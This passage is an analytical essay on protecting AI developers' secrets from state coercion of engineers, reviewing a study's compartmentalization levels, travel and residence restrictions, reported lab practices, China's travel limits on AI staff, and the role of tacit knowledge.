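Several of the new methods work on people who don't know they are being spied on. A state that wants one idea may therefore do better to send someone to chat with an engineer at a conference than to have officers question the engineer at an airport, because the engineer won't notice and may talk to the same person again the next year. The experts considered careless disclosure in conversations and talks a major risk. Compulsion is probably more useful when a state already knows what it wants to ask.

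The study relies on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part separately in writing or by other means. Eight also gave interviews. Before the workshop, experts answered yes or no to whether each method was feasible for attackers at five levels of capability. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with similar scores for defenses, to find levels of security that were too weak or too strong.

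A score made this way shows how many experts agreed that an attack was feasible, not how likely it is to succeed, so it isn't comparable with the percentages that RAND gave for extortion in its study of weights. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalization instead. They list only one expert under AI research and eleven under security engineering, security leadership or hardware security. The group was therefore well qualified to judge break-ins, but less qualified to judge which ideas a rival could use. Nobody tested the recommended defenses against real attackers.

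The study covers compulsion only briefly. One paragraph on extortion mentions threats of "physical, legal, financial, or other harms" and the trick of luring someone into a small offense. Another covers attackers who gain financial or legal leverage over a whole organization, for example through investments that look innocent at first. In both cases the law is a tool for blackmail. The study doesn't examine a government that uses its ordinary powers to question an employee or serve an order on her employer.

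### Compartments from level 1 to level 5

The main defense in the study is compartmentalization, which gives each person only the information their work requires. It has five increasingly strict levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company where one team has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing. Dr. Chen, who selects training data for another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different data.

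| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What officers could learn from her |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| 1 | She reads it in the other team's files, which any employee can open | The recipe |
| 2 | The other team's leader gives her a summary | The summary and the leader's name |
| 3 | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | The summary and the recipe's codeword |
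| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her | The summary |
| 5 | Two researchers write it, a security officer reviews it, and it travels on a drive under a two-person rule | The summary, but not who works on the recipe |

Level 2 brings the biggest improvement for a compelled Dr. Chen and takes almost nothing to implement. From that level up, she doesn't know the recipe, so no threat can make her reveal it. The higher levels mostly stop hackers and willing insiders from collecting more than she has. Level 5 also helps against compulsion, because she can't name a colleague she has never met.

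The recipe's team gets no such protection, since its members have to know the recipe. At level 4, nobody may open the most sensitive material alone. A two-person rule stops an engineer from copying weights because her colleague can refuse. But when two people open a document together, both learn its contents, so in this case the rule can increase the number of people worth detaining.

Other measures at level 4 have the same gap between files and memory. Working copies can expire when a project ends or when a computer loses contact with the network, which protects the files on a seized laptop but not what the engineer remembers. The researchers also suggest giving different people slightly altered versions of a secret, so that a leaked version identifies its source. This could harm an engineer who talks under threat, because if the state's own engineers try the altered recipe and it fails,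 the officers may decide that she lied.

### Restricting where people travel and live

If a developer can't protect what someone remembers, it can try to make that person harder to reach. At level 4, people with access to insights need approval for international trips, especially to high-risk countries. They may work remotely only from a few approved offices, not from hotels. Those with the most sensitive knowledge must also report relationships that could expose them to coercion. Level 5 bans all remote work on insights, and the company can ban travel for some roles. Staff might also have to live on site or next door, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say limits unsupervised contact and makes staff easier to protect.

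These rules would keep the engineer away from the foreign airport, but they wouldn't protect her parents if they live in that country. The rules would also make it easier for her own government to find her. Level 5 also limits some insights to people cleared by one country, such as cleared US persons, and routinely excludes foreign staff. A key split among several countries is safer when its holders live far apart, but Level 5 puts everyone who knows a secret within reach of a single state, which may also vet them and help guard the buildings. A developer can't use the same arrangement to get the best protection against both foreign governments and its own.

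Housing staff on site has a poor record of stopping insiders who want to leak secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs lived at Los Alamos, the closed laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Los Alamos also shows how strict compartmentalization can hinder research. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists discussed each other's work, against the wishes of army security, because he thought they needed to exchange ideas to finish the bomb.

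The RAND experts disagreed in a similar way about whether strong security was worth the lost productivity and the damage to a company's culture. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that the protection would be expensive. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, which most of those with an intelligence background considered essential against states.

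The study gives no figures for the lost productivity, so it can't settle the argument. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas. A company might accept these conditions for a few people and a few secrets, but it would be hard to recruit several hundred researchers if they had to live next to the office.

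### What AI developers reportedly do

Public information about developers' practices is sparse and comes mostly from interviews and the press. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic limits how many employees know about each "compute multiplier," its term for an idea that makes training more efficient. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used "information tents" for sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also reportedly kept some of its technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scans at certain doors.

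These practices resemble levels 2 and 3, with a few measures from level 4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers might already meet the lower levels, but they didn't check. Neither account covers how well the rules work when staff change employers, as they often do in this industry. A researcher who leaves takes her knowledge of every project she worked on, and may not realize which parts her old employer considers secret. If officers stop her two years later, the old employer may never hear about it.

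### China's limits on its own AI staff

China's travel rules for AI staff are the best-documented example of a state restricting people because of what they know, and they have tightened in steps. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the authorities reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit the United States, partly because they feared leaks and poaching. Some engineers at private firms already had to report foreign trips but did not need permission. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get approval to travel abroad.

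The Straits Times notes that China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, and that state companies are known to hold senior executives' passports. Extending the rules to private firms was new. The authorities had also reportedly stopped two founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country while investigating its $2 billion sale to Meta.

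The extension to some executives' families in September applies even to short trips, according to the Bloomberg report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Officials have notified several people and plan to add more. It isn't clear whether every restricted employee's family is affected. The rule isn't an outright ban, but an executive who gets permission to travel may have to leave his family behind, where the government can reach them.

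The public regulation that took effect on September 15 is separate. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that its test is narrower than the phrase "endangering technological security" suggests. A citizen must have broken rules on exports or technology transfer, and the conduct must also be capable of harming industrial or technological security. But the government decides what meets this test. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in an AFP report in The New Indian Express that the terms are vague and easy to adjust, and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from actual cases. People who break the law abroad can also lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

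These limits protect China's secrets by making it harder for other governments to question Chinese engineers, but they don't protect the engineers from the Chinese government. They may also drive away talent, since Bloomberg's reports suggest that ambitious engineers may move abroad early in their careers, before anyone adds them to a list. A developer that imposed its own travel ban would risk losing people in the same way, although its staff could at least resign.

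### How much know-how can anyone put into words?

The best argument against this worry is that experts have what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. If most of an AI developer's knowledge is tacit, a few hours of questioning won't reveal much.

In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that did succeed had personal contact with someone who had already built one. A laser could fail because a wire was slightly too long, and people whose lasers worked didn't always know that the length mattered. Collins later studied Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat them, and a group in Glasgow did so in 1999 after working with the Russians in person.

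Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American designers. The designers relied on judgment that took years to develop and that computer programs couldn't replace. Even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb, the Soviet Union needed until August 1949 to test a near copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could disappear if everyone stopped designing weapons.

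The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of that time went into producing plutonium. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design within three years. They never had to build it, so the experiment shows only that a design is easier to produce than a working factory.

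AI research differs from these cases in ways that mostly help the officers. An exact copy of a program behaves the same way on another computer, whereas no two lasers are quite alike. The state's engineers can test what the compelled engineer tells them in a small training run, perhaps within days, so they can tell whether she left something out and ask her again. They are trained in the same methods and have read the same papers, so one missing sentence may be all they need. AI systems that write and debug code can supply some of the remaining know-how.

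Tacit knowledge does almost nothing to protect a short insight that changes one part of a familiar method, such as a better ratio of text to parameters, a different numerical format or a warning about a dead end. It protects a complete training operation on tens of thousands of chips much better, because the operation involves a long series of decisions about faulty hardware, bad data and unstable runs, and no single engineer could describe them all. A state without experienced staff would struggle to use even a good description.

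Size doesn't protect the written part of such a system, however. A training pipeline with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters per line, takes up two megabytes. Nobody could recite it, but anyone with access could copy it in 20 seconds at a tenth of a megabyte per second. Approval rules and clean travel devices help here, because the engineer can hand over only what she carries or can reach. The developer's main way to protect short insights is to tell fewer people.

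A patient state can also get tacit knowledge by forcing the people who have it to work for the state. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists and their families east, many of them overnight. A year later, rocket engineers from this group helped launch V-2 missiles from Soviet soil. A government that bars its own AI engineers from leaving could likewise move them to a state laboratory and use their knowledge without asking them to explain it. A foreign visitor is harder to use this way, because her disappearance for months would cause a diplomatic dispute and she would teach her colleagues poorly if she were there against her will.

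The table compares what a developer can do about each kind of knowledge. Revoking a fact means making it useless after she has revealed it.

| What the engineer knows | Can the developer split it? | Can the developer revoke it? | How much must she say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key or password | Yes, with key shares or a second login step | Yes, unless the state already has a file that it opens | One line |
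| Where a copy is | Partly, if each team knows only its own servers | Yes, by moving the copy and destroying the old one | A few words |
| Who holds shares or approves | Partly, by hiding approvers from requesters | Slowly, by replacing people | A name |
| How emergency access works | Partly | Yes, by changing the procedure | A few sentences |
| An unfixed weakness | Rarely, because those who fix it must know | Yes, by fixing it | One sentence |
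| Buildings and suppliers | Hardly | Only over years | A few words |
| A short algorithmic insight | Only from other insights, and each keeps its value | No, but it loses value as others discover it | A few sentences |
| A failed line of research | Only by project | No | One sentence |
| A complete training pipeline | Yes, by team | Only access to the code | Tens of thousands of lines, which she would have to copy |
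| Skill from experience | It is already spread over many people | No | Months of working together |
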